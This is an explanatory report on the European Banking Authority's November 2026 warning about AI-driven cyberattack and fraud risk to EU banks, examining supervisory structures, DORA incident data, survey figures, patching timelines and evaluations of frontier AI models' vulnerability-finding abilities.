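# The European Banking Authority's November 2026 warning on AI, bank cyberattacks and fraud

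## The European Banking Authority and how it watches bank risk

On 19 November 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union agency that writes common rules for banks, warned that the use of artificial intelligence is raising the risk of cyberattacks and fraud against them. The news agency AFP reported the warning the same day, in Ensegundos.do's *La IA aumenta el riesgo de ciberataques y fraudes bancarios* (2026). The warning came with the EBA's Autumn 2026 Risk Assessment Report, a regular review of banks in the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA), which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Overall, though, the EBA found that banks remain resilient, with strong capital, liquidity and profits, as it wrote in *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026).

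The warning's value depends partly on where the EBA gets its information and partly on what the EBA can do if a bank ignores the warning.

### What the EBA can and cannot do

The EU set up the EBA through a 2010 regulation, after the financial crisis. Its main product is the Single Rulebook, the common rules for banks across the EU, for which it drafts detailed technical standards and guidelines. It also tries to make supervisors in different countries apply those rules in the same way, so it reviews their work, mediates between them and can investigate breaches of EU law. It periodically runs a stress test, which calculates how much capital banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 test, banks stayed above their minimum requirements, according to GRC Report's *EBA Expands Oversight Role as DORA & MiCA Reshape European Banking Supervision* (2026).

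The EBA's role is usually indirect, as its recent review of supervisors, rather than banks, shows. In 2022 the EBA made recommendations to supervisors on how to assess banks' information and communication technology (ICT). Its follow-up, published in February 2026, found that supervisors had made some progress but needed to do more work and invest more before these assessments would be consistent across the EU.

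The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, which EU law calls significant institutions. National authorities supervise the smaller ones and the banks of countries outside the ECB's system. These supervisors send inspectors into a bank, demand that it fix what they find, and set the capital it must hold. They also grade it, usually once a year, in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest round found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters. Unlike the ECB and national authorities, the EBA can make a bank act on such findings only through some rare legal procedures.

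The EBA does have direct tasks in parts of the crypto-asset market, in checking the models that banks share to calculate collateral on derivatives, and in overseeing technology companies that the financial sector depends on. GRC Report saw a shift in the authority's 2025 annual report from writing rules towards this sort of hands-on oversight. The EBA has made that shift, but much more for crypto issuers and technology companies than for banks.

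The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings and recommendations but does not supervise banks. The EBA has two sister agencies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers financial markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and pension funds. Together the three are the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), and they publish joint risk updates. In the latest, they named external dependencies, emerging technologies and private credit as key vulnerabilities, as the EBA announced in *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026).

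The response to AI cyber risks in summer 2026 shows how the EU's supervisory bodies work together. On 7 July the ESRB published a warning about cyber risks from the most capable AI models, which it had adopted on 25 June under the powers cited in *Warnung des Europäischen Ausschusses für Systemrisiken vom 25. Juni 2026* (2026). The ECB wrote to the significant institutions it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The three European Supervisory Authorities issued a joint statement calling for, among other things, a more consistent supervisory approach, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). The *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) says that other competent authorities "may set their supervisory expectations accordingly",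 which leaves the choice to those authorities. The agencies can press for a common approach, but instructions to a particular bank have to come from its own supervisor.

### How a Risk Assessment Report is made

Article 32 of the EBA's founding regulation requires it to monitor markets and inform the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission, the ESRB and the general public, according to *Risk reports and other thematic work*. EBA economists write the risk report, and then a standing committee and the Board of Supervisors, whose voting members are the heads of the national supervisory authorities, comment on it. Bank supervisors therefore help shape the text, which keeps it close to what they know and may help explain its careful phrasing.

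The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* draws on supervisory returns, a questionnaire to banks, and what the EBA calls market intelligence. The details below come from the spring 2026 edition, which has the same structure as the others in the series.

Most of the figures come from supervisory returns, the standard forms banks file on their loans, losses, capital and liquidity. Supervisors send the data to the EBA every quarter. The spring sample had 161 banks from 30 countries, holding more than 80% of the sector's assets. Of these, 129 were top-level banking groups and the rest were subsidiaries of such groups. Including these subsidiaries allowed the EBA to give figures for four countries with no top-level group in the sample.

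Because banks fill in the same forms, the returns are good for comparing countries and following trends over several years, but much less useful for anything new. Most of the spring figures described banks as of 31 December 2025, about half a year before publication. A loss enters the data only when a bank has booked it, so an attack that the bank repelled leaves little trace, and the published loss totals do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not. A few very large groups dominate the EBA's averages, which are generally weighted by size, and many small banks are not in the sample at all, although the EBA thinks small banks may be particularly vulnerable to the newest AI models.

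The EBA fills some of these gaps with its Risk Assessment Questionnaire, in which it asks banks twice a year what they see and expect. Eighty-five banks answered the spring edition in February and March 2026. Their answers can reveal concerns before they turn into losses, and they cover things that balance sheets don't record, such as how many attacks a bank has faced. But the banks are reporting on themselves, and some of the questions need careful reading.

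When asked in spring 2026 what drives operational risk, 74% of banks named cyber risk and data security, down from 82% a year earlier. The shares naming fraud and IT failures also fell. The EBA suggested that this might reflect better management of technology risks. That is possible, but each bank could pick no more than three drivers, so the answers are something like a ranking. A bank that had become more worried about legal risk, for example, could drop cyber risk from its three without feeling any safer from hackers.

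In the spring survey, 56% of banks reported no cyberattack in the first half of 2026 that caused, or could have caused, a major ICT-related incident, up from 49% in the previous round. Among 85 banks, that difference is about six banks. The banks answered in February and March, so their answers can't cover the full six months. They also answered before an April 2026 paper in which CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, cautioned that AI was changing the economics of finding software flaws. The survey is therefore a fair guide to banks' experience over the preceding winter but contains very little information about what happened later.

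Market intelligence is the least structured of the three. It consists largely of informal discussions that the EBA holds as part of its regular risk work, together with qualitative information about individual banks. It can bring a concern into the report within weeks, well before the quarterly data arrive, and it helps the EBA interpret numbers that are ambiguous on their own. However, outsiders can't check it. When the EBA writes of "wide-ranging concerns among banks and supervisors", readers learn that people in a position to know are worried, but not how many or on what evidence.

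### Operational risk and the capital banks hold against it

The warning about AI is in the report's section on operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Such losses can come from a payment sent twice by mistake, a rogue trader, a crashed data centre, a fine for mis-selling, a forged transfer or a cyberattack. Operational risk is separate from credit risk, which a bank takes when it lends to a company that may not repay.

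Most of these losses are small. Banks reported about 3.9 million loss events in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, while total losses fell by 5% to €15.2 billion. That is an average of just under €4,000 per event, though the figure is rough because the total includes corrections to losses from earlier years. Losses from ICT events rose from €0.65 billion to about €0.73 billion, or about a twentieth of the total.

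A bank can treat the small losses as a running cost, and it holds capital for the rare large ones. Capital is mostly money that shareholders have paid in and profits that the bank has kept. The bank does not have to repay it on a fixed date, so capital can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. A bank earns interest for taking credit risk and can refuse a doubtful borrower, but it cannot refuse operational risk, which comes with doing any business.

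Since January 2025 the EU has calculated this capital charge in a new way, under a revised Capital Requirements Regulation known as CRR3. The calculation starts from a "business indicator", which measures the size of a bank's business from its income and some of its expenses, averaged over three years. The minimum requirement is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €5 billion:

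0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €4 billion = €0.72 billion

The formula does not include the bank's own past losses. The international standard behind the EU rules allows regulators to adjust the charge for them, but EU legislators decided against this.

According to the spring report, operational risk made up 13.4% of banks' total capital requirements at the end of 2025, up from 10.6% a year earlier, and was the second-largest component after credit risk. If the requirements for all other risks had stayed the same, the requirement for operational risk would have risen by about 30% in a year. EBA analysts attributed the increase "to some extent" to the new rules, and presented it in a passage about operational risks becoming more systemic. But the charge follows the size of a bank's business, so it would not have changed with the number of cyberattacks that year. The increase is therefore almost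 no evidence that banks have become easier to attack or defraud.

Weak cyber defences can still raise a bank's capital requirement through the annual SREP review. After the review, a supervisor can set an additional requirement for that bank alone, and may consider poor control of technology risk among other factors.

### What DORA requires of banks

Capital helps a bank survive a loss, but it doesn't restore a failed payment system. The EU addresses such failures through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that has applied since January 2025 to banks and most other financial firms, including insurers, investment firms and payment companies.

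Under DORA, a bank must know which computer systems its important services depend on, protect them, watch for intrusions, and keep working backups and recovery plans. The bank's top management is responsible for this and cannot simply leave it to the IT department. The same duties cover the AI systems a bank uses.

When a bank has an ICT-related incident, it has to classify it by criteria such as the number of clients affected, the length of the outage and the loss of data. If the incident is major, the bank reports it to its supervisor in stages: a first notice within hours, a fuller report within days and a final report, including the cause, about a month later. The supervisor passes the reports to the EBA. This gives the EU authorities a common record of serious technology failures across the financial sector, which they did not have before 2025. The three European Supervisory Authorities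 published a joint report on this record in June 2026 and concluded that ICT risks are increasingly borderless and interconnected, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross border ICT risks in finance* (2026).

By March 2026 the EBA had received over 18,000 incident reports, but the number of incidents is considerably smaller because one incident can produce an initial report, several intermediate ones and a final one. About 5% of the incidents turned out not to be major. System failures, rather than attacks, were the most common category, especially at banks.

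DORA also requires every bank to test its important systems regularly for weaknesses. Banks that supervisors select, generally the larger ones, must also let skilled testers attack their live systems at least every three years, using the same methods as criminals or hostile states.

The remaining duties concern outside companies. A bank that rents computing power or software from an ICT provider stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations. It must keep a register of its ICT contracts and secure the right to information from the provider. For important services, it must also secure the right to inspect the provider and have a plan for leaving without interrupting its business. These terms can be hard to get from a very large cloud company, and even a careful bank cannot see how many of its competitors rely on the same supplier.

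DORA therefore adds direct oversight of critical ICT providers, of which the authorities have so far designated 19. Each provider has one of the three European Supervisory Authorities as its lead overseer, depending on which part of the financial sector uses it most, although GRC Report described the EBA as the lead overseer of all 19. The lead overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and fine a provider that refuses to cooperate, but it can only recommend changes to the provider's practices. If the provider doesn't follow the recommendations, its customers' supervisors can, as a last resort, order a bank to suspend the service or end the contract.

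## What the November 2026 report says and what its figures show

AI was one topic among many in the EBA's Autumn 2026 report. The title of its announcement lists sovereign debt pressures, borrowers' vulnerabilities and rising cyber threats, in that order. The EBA released the report with the results of its autumn questionnaire to banks and a note on lending to small and medium-sized companies. Its summary, which does not use the word AI, called for continued vigilance over geopolitical uncertainty, possible falls in the price of government bonds, growing links within the financial sector and "evolving operational threats".

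The warning appears in the report's discussion of operational risk, which AFP summarised in an article that La Nación published in Costa Rica as *Organismo europeo alerta sobre riesgos de la inteligencia artificial para los bancos*. According to AFP, the EBA wrote that digitalisation creates opportunities while changing operational risks, and that geopolitical tensions could amplify the threats to banks and critical financial infrastructure. It warned that dependence on the main IT providers could let a disruption spread to many institutions. It also said that banks expect AI to make their staff more productive and improve customer service, and that they already use it to find weaknesses in their systems and strengthen their controls.

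The EBA viewed banks' capital, liquidity and profits as favourably in November as it had in the spring edition, the *Risk Assessment Report of the European Banking Authority* (2026), published in June. Banks' return on equity was then above 10%, and their capital was about five percentage points above what supervisors require and recommend.

Banks told the EBA that they expected profitability to improve slightly in 2027 and 2028, mainly because they planned to spend less on staff and administration. The EBA thought these plans could prove rather optimistic, because administrative spending includes technology, in which banks may have to invest more.

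The survey and loss figures below also come from the June edition, and the incident counts from a separate report on 2025. All describe conditions before the autumn, so they are background to the November warning rather than its findings.

### Three claims in one headline

AFP's story opens with a paraphrase, that the use of AI raises the risk of cyberattacks and fraud against banks. It doesn't specify who is using the AI. It could be criminals attacking banks, or the banks themselves, whose new systems might fail or give criminals a way in. A quick reader might also combine this with the warning about technology providers a few lines later. The EBA makes all three claims, but with different degrees of confidence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

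The EBA has been firmest about attackers. It was fairly sure that AI helps them, but much less sure by how much. In June it wrote that frontier AI models, the most capable general models available, are "at the very least, further increasing cyber risk", and that AI increasingly amplifies social engineering, in which criminals trick people into giving up credentials or making payments. The EBA was more careful in its press release, *EU/EEA banks remain resilient amid rising geopolitical, market and technological risks*, where it wrote only that the models "may further amplify" operational and cyber risks. For the possible size of the change, it relied on CERT-EU, which had cautioned that the most advanced models could bring a generational jump in exploiting software flaws without human help.

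The EBA has said less about the danger from banks' own AI. Its June edition lists potential risks, including operational failures, biased results, poor data, legal trouble and market risk from algorithmic trading. The EBA added that the consequences could be systemic, but it attached no case or loss figure to any of these risks. The passages on banks' own AI that AFP reported in November were about its benefits. So far, the EBA has given a reasonable list of things to watch, not a finding that banks' AI has already made them less safe.

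The claim about providers does not depend on AI. A failure at a large cloud company can stop many banks from working, whatever software they run on it. AI adds to the problem mainly because banks buy it from a few companies. In November the EBA wrote that disruption "could" spread in this way, without estimating how likely that is.

The authorities often present these risks together. In September the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA named dependence on ICT providers outside the EEA as a particular concern, alongside growing cyber risks from more sophisticated AI models, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Eba-Eiopa-Esma*. The foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) gives both rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few providers as examples of the risks that AI raises. Grouping the risks makes sense in a short foreword, but it becomes a problem when someone cites a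 cloud outage as evidence about hackers who use AI.

The EBA is also concerned about banks' growing exposure to investment funds, private credit firms and other non-bank lenders. This exposure had reached around 10% of banks' total assets by the June edition. It could also spread losses, but these would be credit and market losses, unrelated to shared computer systems.

The remark that banks use AI to find their own weaknesses qualifies the first claim. Attackers and defenders can both use these models to find flaws, and a bank that finds a flaw before an attacker does can remove it. Better models could therefore leave a bank safer or less safe, depending on who searches first and how quickly the bank can fix what it finds. In June the EBA expected defenders to find it very difficult to repair flaws as fast as the new models could expose them.

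### What banks reported about attacks

The EBA's emphasis on AI is fairly new. The December 2025 *Risk Assessment Report of the European Banking Authority* (2025) covered technology in a section on digitalisation and ICT-related risks. Six months later, the EBA gave the most capable AI models their own heading. In the press release for the December edition, the EBA wrote that cyber threats, fraud and legal risks were keeping operational risk high. It singled out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding.

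Over the same period, banks' answers to the EBA's questionnaire became somewhat more reassuring. The table shows the figures as the EBA reported them in June 2026. The middle column is from the survey round before the December 2025 edition.

| Share of banks | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack that caused, or could have caused, a major ICT-related incident | 42% | 49% | 56% |
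| No attack that actually caused one | not given | 71% | 78% |
| 11 or more attacks | not given | 7% | 11% |
| Named cyber risk and data security as a main driver of operational risk | 82% | not given | 74% |

In the latest round, 44% of banks had faced at least one attack that could have caused a major incident, and 22% had faced one that did. So about half of the banks that faced such an attack had a major incident, down from 57% in the previous round. The EBA concluded that the impact of cyber threats seemed contained and that banks' defences seemed to have improved.

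The figure for 11 or more attacks moved in the other direction. Among banks that faced any attack, the share with at least 11 rose from about one in seven to one in four. Attackers may have been concentrating on fewer banks, and the total number of attacks may have risen even while more banks faced none. Political campaigns could produce this pattern, because activists can hit the same bank repeatedly with DDoS attacks. The survey can't confirm either possibility, because its "11 or more" category includes both a bank with 12 attacks and a bank with 300.

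All of these changes are small in absolute terms. If 85 banks answered in each round, the increase from 7% to 11% is an increase from six banks to nine. Some of the movement could also be chance. For two random samples of 85 banks, with shares near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 85) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points

A 7-point improvement from one round to the next is less than one standard error, so chance alone would often produce it. The 14-point improvement over the whole year is nearly two standard errors, which chance would produce much less often. The calculation is rough, because the EBA doesn't pick its banks at random and many of them probably answer every time, which would make a real change easier to detect. Still, a single round is weak evidence of either improvement or decline.

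In the June edition, 52% of banks named fraud as a driver of operational risk, placing it second, ahead of conduct and legal risk at 45% and IT failures at 31%. The EBA wrote that fraud risk had grown sharply over three years, although fewer banks named it than a year earlier. It said the main causes were stolen customer credentials, social engineering, online fraud and payment fraud. Criminals can use AI for all of these, but the survey did not measure how often they do.

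The attack figures in the table can also omit fraud. A criminal who talks a customer into sending money does not have to break into the bank's systems, so the customer or the bank can lose money without the bank having a cyberattack to report. AI could therefore be making fraud much worse while the attack figures improve.

### Why the average ICT loss doubled

One figure in the June edition does look like a sign of more damaging attacks. Banks reported about 46,000 new ICT loss events in 2024 and about 26,000 in 2025, a fall of 43%. Their losses from ICT events nevertheless rose, from about €0.65 billion to about €0.73 billion. The average loss per event therefore doubled:

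2024: €650 million ÷ 46,000 ≈ €14,000

2025: €730 million ÷ 26,000 ≈ €28,000

The EBA took this as a sign of "a growing impact when ICT risks materialise". That may be right, but the average can rise substantially without individual events becoming more expensive.

As a hypothetical example, if the 20,000 events missing from the 2025 figures were minor ones costing €500 each, they would have cost €10 million in total. The other 26,000 events of 2024 would have cost €640 million, or about €24,600 each. Three-quarters of the increase in the average would then come from banks recording fewer small events. Banks might have had fewer of them or changed how they classify them. The EBA did not explain the fall in recorded events.

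That leaves an €80 million increase in total losses across all the banks in the sample. A single event can account for that much. The theft of more than $109 million from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa in autumn 2026 was of a similar size, although it happened too late to affect these figures.

The loss total also includes corrections to losses from earlier periods, while the event count covers only new events. If a bank decided in 2025 that a 2023 outage had cost more than it first thought, the average loss per event for 2025 would rise without any new event.

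ICT loss events include failed software updates and data centre failures as well as intrusions, and banks do not record whether an attacker used AI. More damaging AI-assisted attacks could explain the doubling, but a few costly outages or a change in record-keeping could explain it equally well. The doubling is a reason for supervisors to examine the largest ICT losses of 2025, but it is very weak evidence about AI.

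ICT events deserve that attention because, although they made up less than 1% of all operational loss events in 2025, each cost on average about seven times as much as a typical operational loss. The total number of loss events rose by 25% that year, but the number of ICT events fell, so the increase must have come from other kinds of event, possibly including fraud.

### The 3,383 major incidents of 2025

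Loss figures miss failures that interrupted a service but cost the bank little, although DORA's incident reports include them. The European Supervisory Authorities published their first annual count in June 2026, in the *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026). The report records 3,383 major incidents for 2025, each with a high adverse impact on systems that support a firm's critical or important functions. The count covers the whole financial sector, including insurers, investment firms and payment companies as well as banks.

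About 10% of the incidents, or roughly 340, were related to cybersecurity, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* (2026). System failures accounted for 51%, external events for 27% and payment-related incidents for 18%. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because one incident can belong to several categories.

Nearly 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and two-thirds caused little or no disruption to transactions. One in 100, or about 34, affected more than a million transactions. The authorities cautioned against treating the total as evidence of a structural weakness, since a complex and highly digital sector will always have some failures. They saw the small number of cyber incidents as a sign that firms' protection and detection were working.

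That interpretation is plausible, but a low count could have other causes. A firm cannot report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Firms may also apply the rules differently. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed to inconsistent reporting practices across the EU, and the authorities planned to improve data quality during 2026. Some of this is to be expected in the first year of a new reporting system.

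The sector-wide figure also hides large differences between firms. The authorities counted 0.18 major incidents per regulated firm, which implies about 19,000 firms. The 340 cyber incidents in a year therefore average about one for every 55 firms. In the EBA's survey, 29% of banks had an attack that caused a major incident in the second half of 2025 alone. Both figures can be right, because the banks in the survey are probably much larger than the average financial firm, with more systems to attack and more money to steal. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that cyberattacks are a small problem for big banks.

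The incident count offers more support for the claim about providers. Nearly a third of the incidents (about 1,100) began with a failure at a third party, such as an IT provider, another financial institution or an infrastructure operator. A third of incidents affected more than one country, and nearly 8% (about 270) affected more than ten.

Outside failures are a common cause of serious incidents, but how far they spread from firm to firm is less clear. Fewer than 18% of incidents affected other financial firms. An incident at a bank with customers in 12 countries will cross borders even if no shared provider is involved. Because firms report their own incidents, the count can include one provider's outage several times, so there may have been fewer than 1,100 separate provider failures.

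### Whether the figures support the warning

A sceptic can make a good case from these numbers that AI has not made attacks on banks much cheaper or more effective. If it had, at least some of the figures should look worse. Criminals have had AI tools for several years, and the EBA wrote that AI was amplifying social engineering. Yet the share of banks free of serious attacks rose in two successive rounds of the survey, and total operational losses fell in 2025. Only about a tenth of major incidents were related to cybersecurity, and the EBA wrote in June that "cyberattacks have not materially increased".

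None of the figures suggests that AI had already set off a wave of successful attacks on banks by early 2026, and the EBA didn't claim that it had. The sceptic's objection therefore largely succeeds against anyone who thinks so. The incident count is the weakest part of the sceptic's case, though, because DORA reporting began in January 2025 and there is no earlier year to compare with. Cyber incidents are also such a small part of the total that a large change could be easy to miss. If they rose by half in 2026, the overall count would increase by only 5%.

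The loss data and the incident count end in December 2025, so they cannot show what attackers would do with models they did not have at the time. Banks answered the survey in February and March 2026, before CERT-EU published its caution about the most advanced models in April and the EBA took it up in June.

The kinds of attack in the data also call for caution. Among the cyber incidents that banks reported under DORA, the most common techniques were DDoS attacks, identity theft and the theft or manipulation of data. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also found that DDoS attacks made up a large majority of reported incidents in the financial sector in 2025. A DDoS attack overwhelms a system with traffic, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the bank's software. The new models are worrying mainly because they can find such flaws. A count made up largely of DDoS attacks could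 stay flat or fall even as intrusions through software flaws became more frequent and more serious.

The authorities seem to have seen 2025 as a fairly good year without assuming that the next would be like it. When they published the incident count in June, they also noted that the recent development of highly capable AI tools should encourage firms to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026).

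This reply explains why the figures can't refute the warning, but they can't confirm it either, for the same reason. The case for the warning has to rest on other evidence, mainly what the new models can do in tests and how well prepared banks are.

There is some evidence on banks' preparedness, and it is less comforting than the survey. In its latest annual review, the ECB found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters, as Walker reported the day after the EBA's warning. The poor scores are more worrying, because the 92% probably includes many minor deficiencies. These results seem at odds with the EBA's impression in June that banks' defences had improved, but defences can improve and still be inadequate. The EBA was also inferring the strength of defences from how few banks had suffered serious attacks, and a bank with weak controls can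 go a year without one. The ECB's review is therefore a better guide to how banks would cope with stronger attackers.

The incident figures for 2026 will be a better test of the EBA's warning, because they will be the first that the authorities can compare with an earlier year and because firms must state the cause of each major incident in their final report. If the new models are helping attackers as much as the EBA fears, intrusions through software flaws should make up a growing share of cyber incidents. A flat share would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that attackers are making little use of the models or that banks are using them to find and repair the flaws first.

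## AI models that find software flaws

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to enter a system, steal its data or stop it working. Banks used to be partly protected because few people had the skill and time to find serious vulnerabilities. AI models have made the search much easier for both attackers and banks, so how quickly a bank can fix its flaws matters more.

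### From discovery to repair

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker. By convention, the researcher then keeps the details secret for up to 90 days to give the maker time to write a fix. Once the maker releases the fix, each bank that uses the software has to install it, which is called patching.

Banks can rarely install a software fix on the day it is released. The fix might break something else, so they test it, plan how to undo it and wait for a time when they can interrupt the system. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to do this, according to CERT-EU's April paper *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, which the EBA drew on in June.

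Attackers have less to do than the bank. Once a patch is public, they know that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. They need only one attack that works, and a failed attempt does them little harm, whereas a faulty patch can stop a bank's payments. AI can speed up the technical work on both sides, but the bank spends much of its time on testing and precautions.

The table shows a hypothetical case in which the maker releases a correction on day 0. The numbers are illustrative.

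| | Without AI | AI helps only the attacker | AI helps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has a working attack | day 20 | day 1 | day 1 |
| Bank finishes patching | day 30 | day 30 | day 15 |
| Days on which the bank is exposed | 10 | 29 | 14 |

In the last column, the bank has halved its patching time but is exposed for longer than it was without AI, because the attacker saved 19 days and the bank saved only 15. To get back to ten days of exposure, the bank would have to finish patching by day 11. Exposure doesn't always lead to a break-in, since the bank has other defences and attackers may choose another target.

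The example also assumes that attackers start work when the correction appears. If they find the flaw before the maker does, it is a zero-day, and the bank is exposed before a correction is available. CERT-EU cited an estimate by Google that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days. This means that the first attack came, on average, a week before the correction.

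That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited secretly for months could lower it sharply. CERT-EU published the figure in the same month that the most capable model appeared, so the newest models can't have caused the fall. The figure still shows that faster patching would not be enough. A bank also needs to notice intruders quickly, keep its systems separate from one another and expose fewer of them to the internet. CERT-EU recommended all of these, along with repairing critical flaws in exposed systems within days.

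### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic thought such a model could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive, and the company did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block dangerous uses.

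Anthropic had not built the model specifically for this work. It attributed the model's skill with software flaws to its general ability to write and reason about code. In July the ESRB concluded from this, in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), that other developers would probably soon have similar models and that a model trained deliberately to find flaws might be even better.

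Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software first. The project had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US bank JPMorganChase. It also included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Starting with software makers made sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the fix benefits.

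The partners soon found more flaws than people could repair. By 22 May they had found over 10,000 serious ones in their own software, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious.

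Repairs were much slower. The people who maintain open-source software had corrected 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the flaws were still within the normal 90-day period, and Anthropic probably missed some corrections. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to correct on average, but this presumably counts only finished corrections, so the true average could be longer. Banks then had to install each correction.

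On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries. It also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was for selected users.

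The first partners therefore had a head start of about nine weeks over the general public. A company could complete its normal patching cycle once or perhaps twice in that time, but it would need much longer to work through thousands of new flaws. The safeguards on Fable 5 may have lengthened the head start over criminals, depending on how well they worked.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, so independent tests matter. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). The group distinguished between finding a flaw and developing an exploit, a working way to use the flaw.

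Epoch AI found a clear jump in AI models' ability to develop exploits. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this ability, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI thought the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

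The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. At 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages at finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

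The clearest evidence of a jump in AI ability is for developing exploits, which is also the more worrying finding for banks. Once a software maker releases a patch, anyone can tell that a flaw exists, but developing the exploit still slows attackers down. Epoch AI's index can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, because only one of its tests is explicitly about defence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It found a particularly large improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to the ESRB. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the newest could finish it.

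In November 2025, AISI estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

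Some security specialists thought in May that the early fears were exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users found that people still had to direct the models and check their results. This need for skilled users limits what an amateur criminal could do. The absence of a disaster by May is weaker evidence that the fears were exaggerated, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to defenders.

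### Who can use the most capable models

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named at launch. According to the ESRB, access went mainly to US institutions at first and later reached some in the EU, though not in every member state. Anthropic mentioned an unnamed "partner bank" in its May update and did not list the partners that joined in June. Neither Anthropic nor the ESRB named a European bank, so it is unclear from their accounts whether any large euro area bank has used Mythos Preview on its own systems.

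Europeans could also lose the access they had. Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing them, because of a US export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers, including the US companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older preview version, but that ENISA lost its access.

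By 27 June the US government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine.

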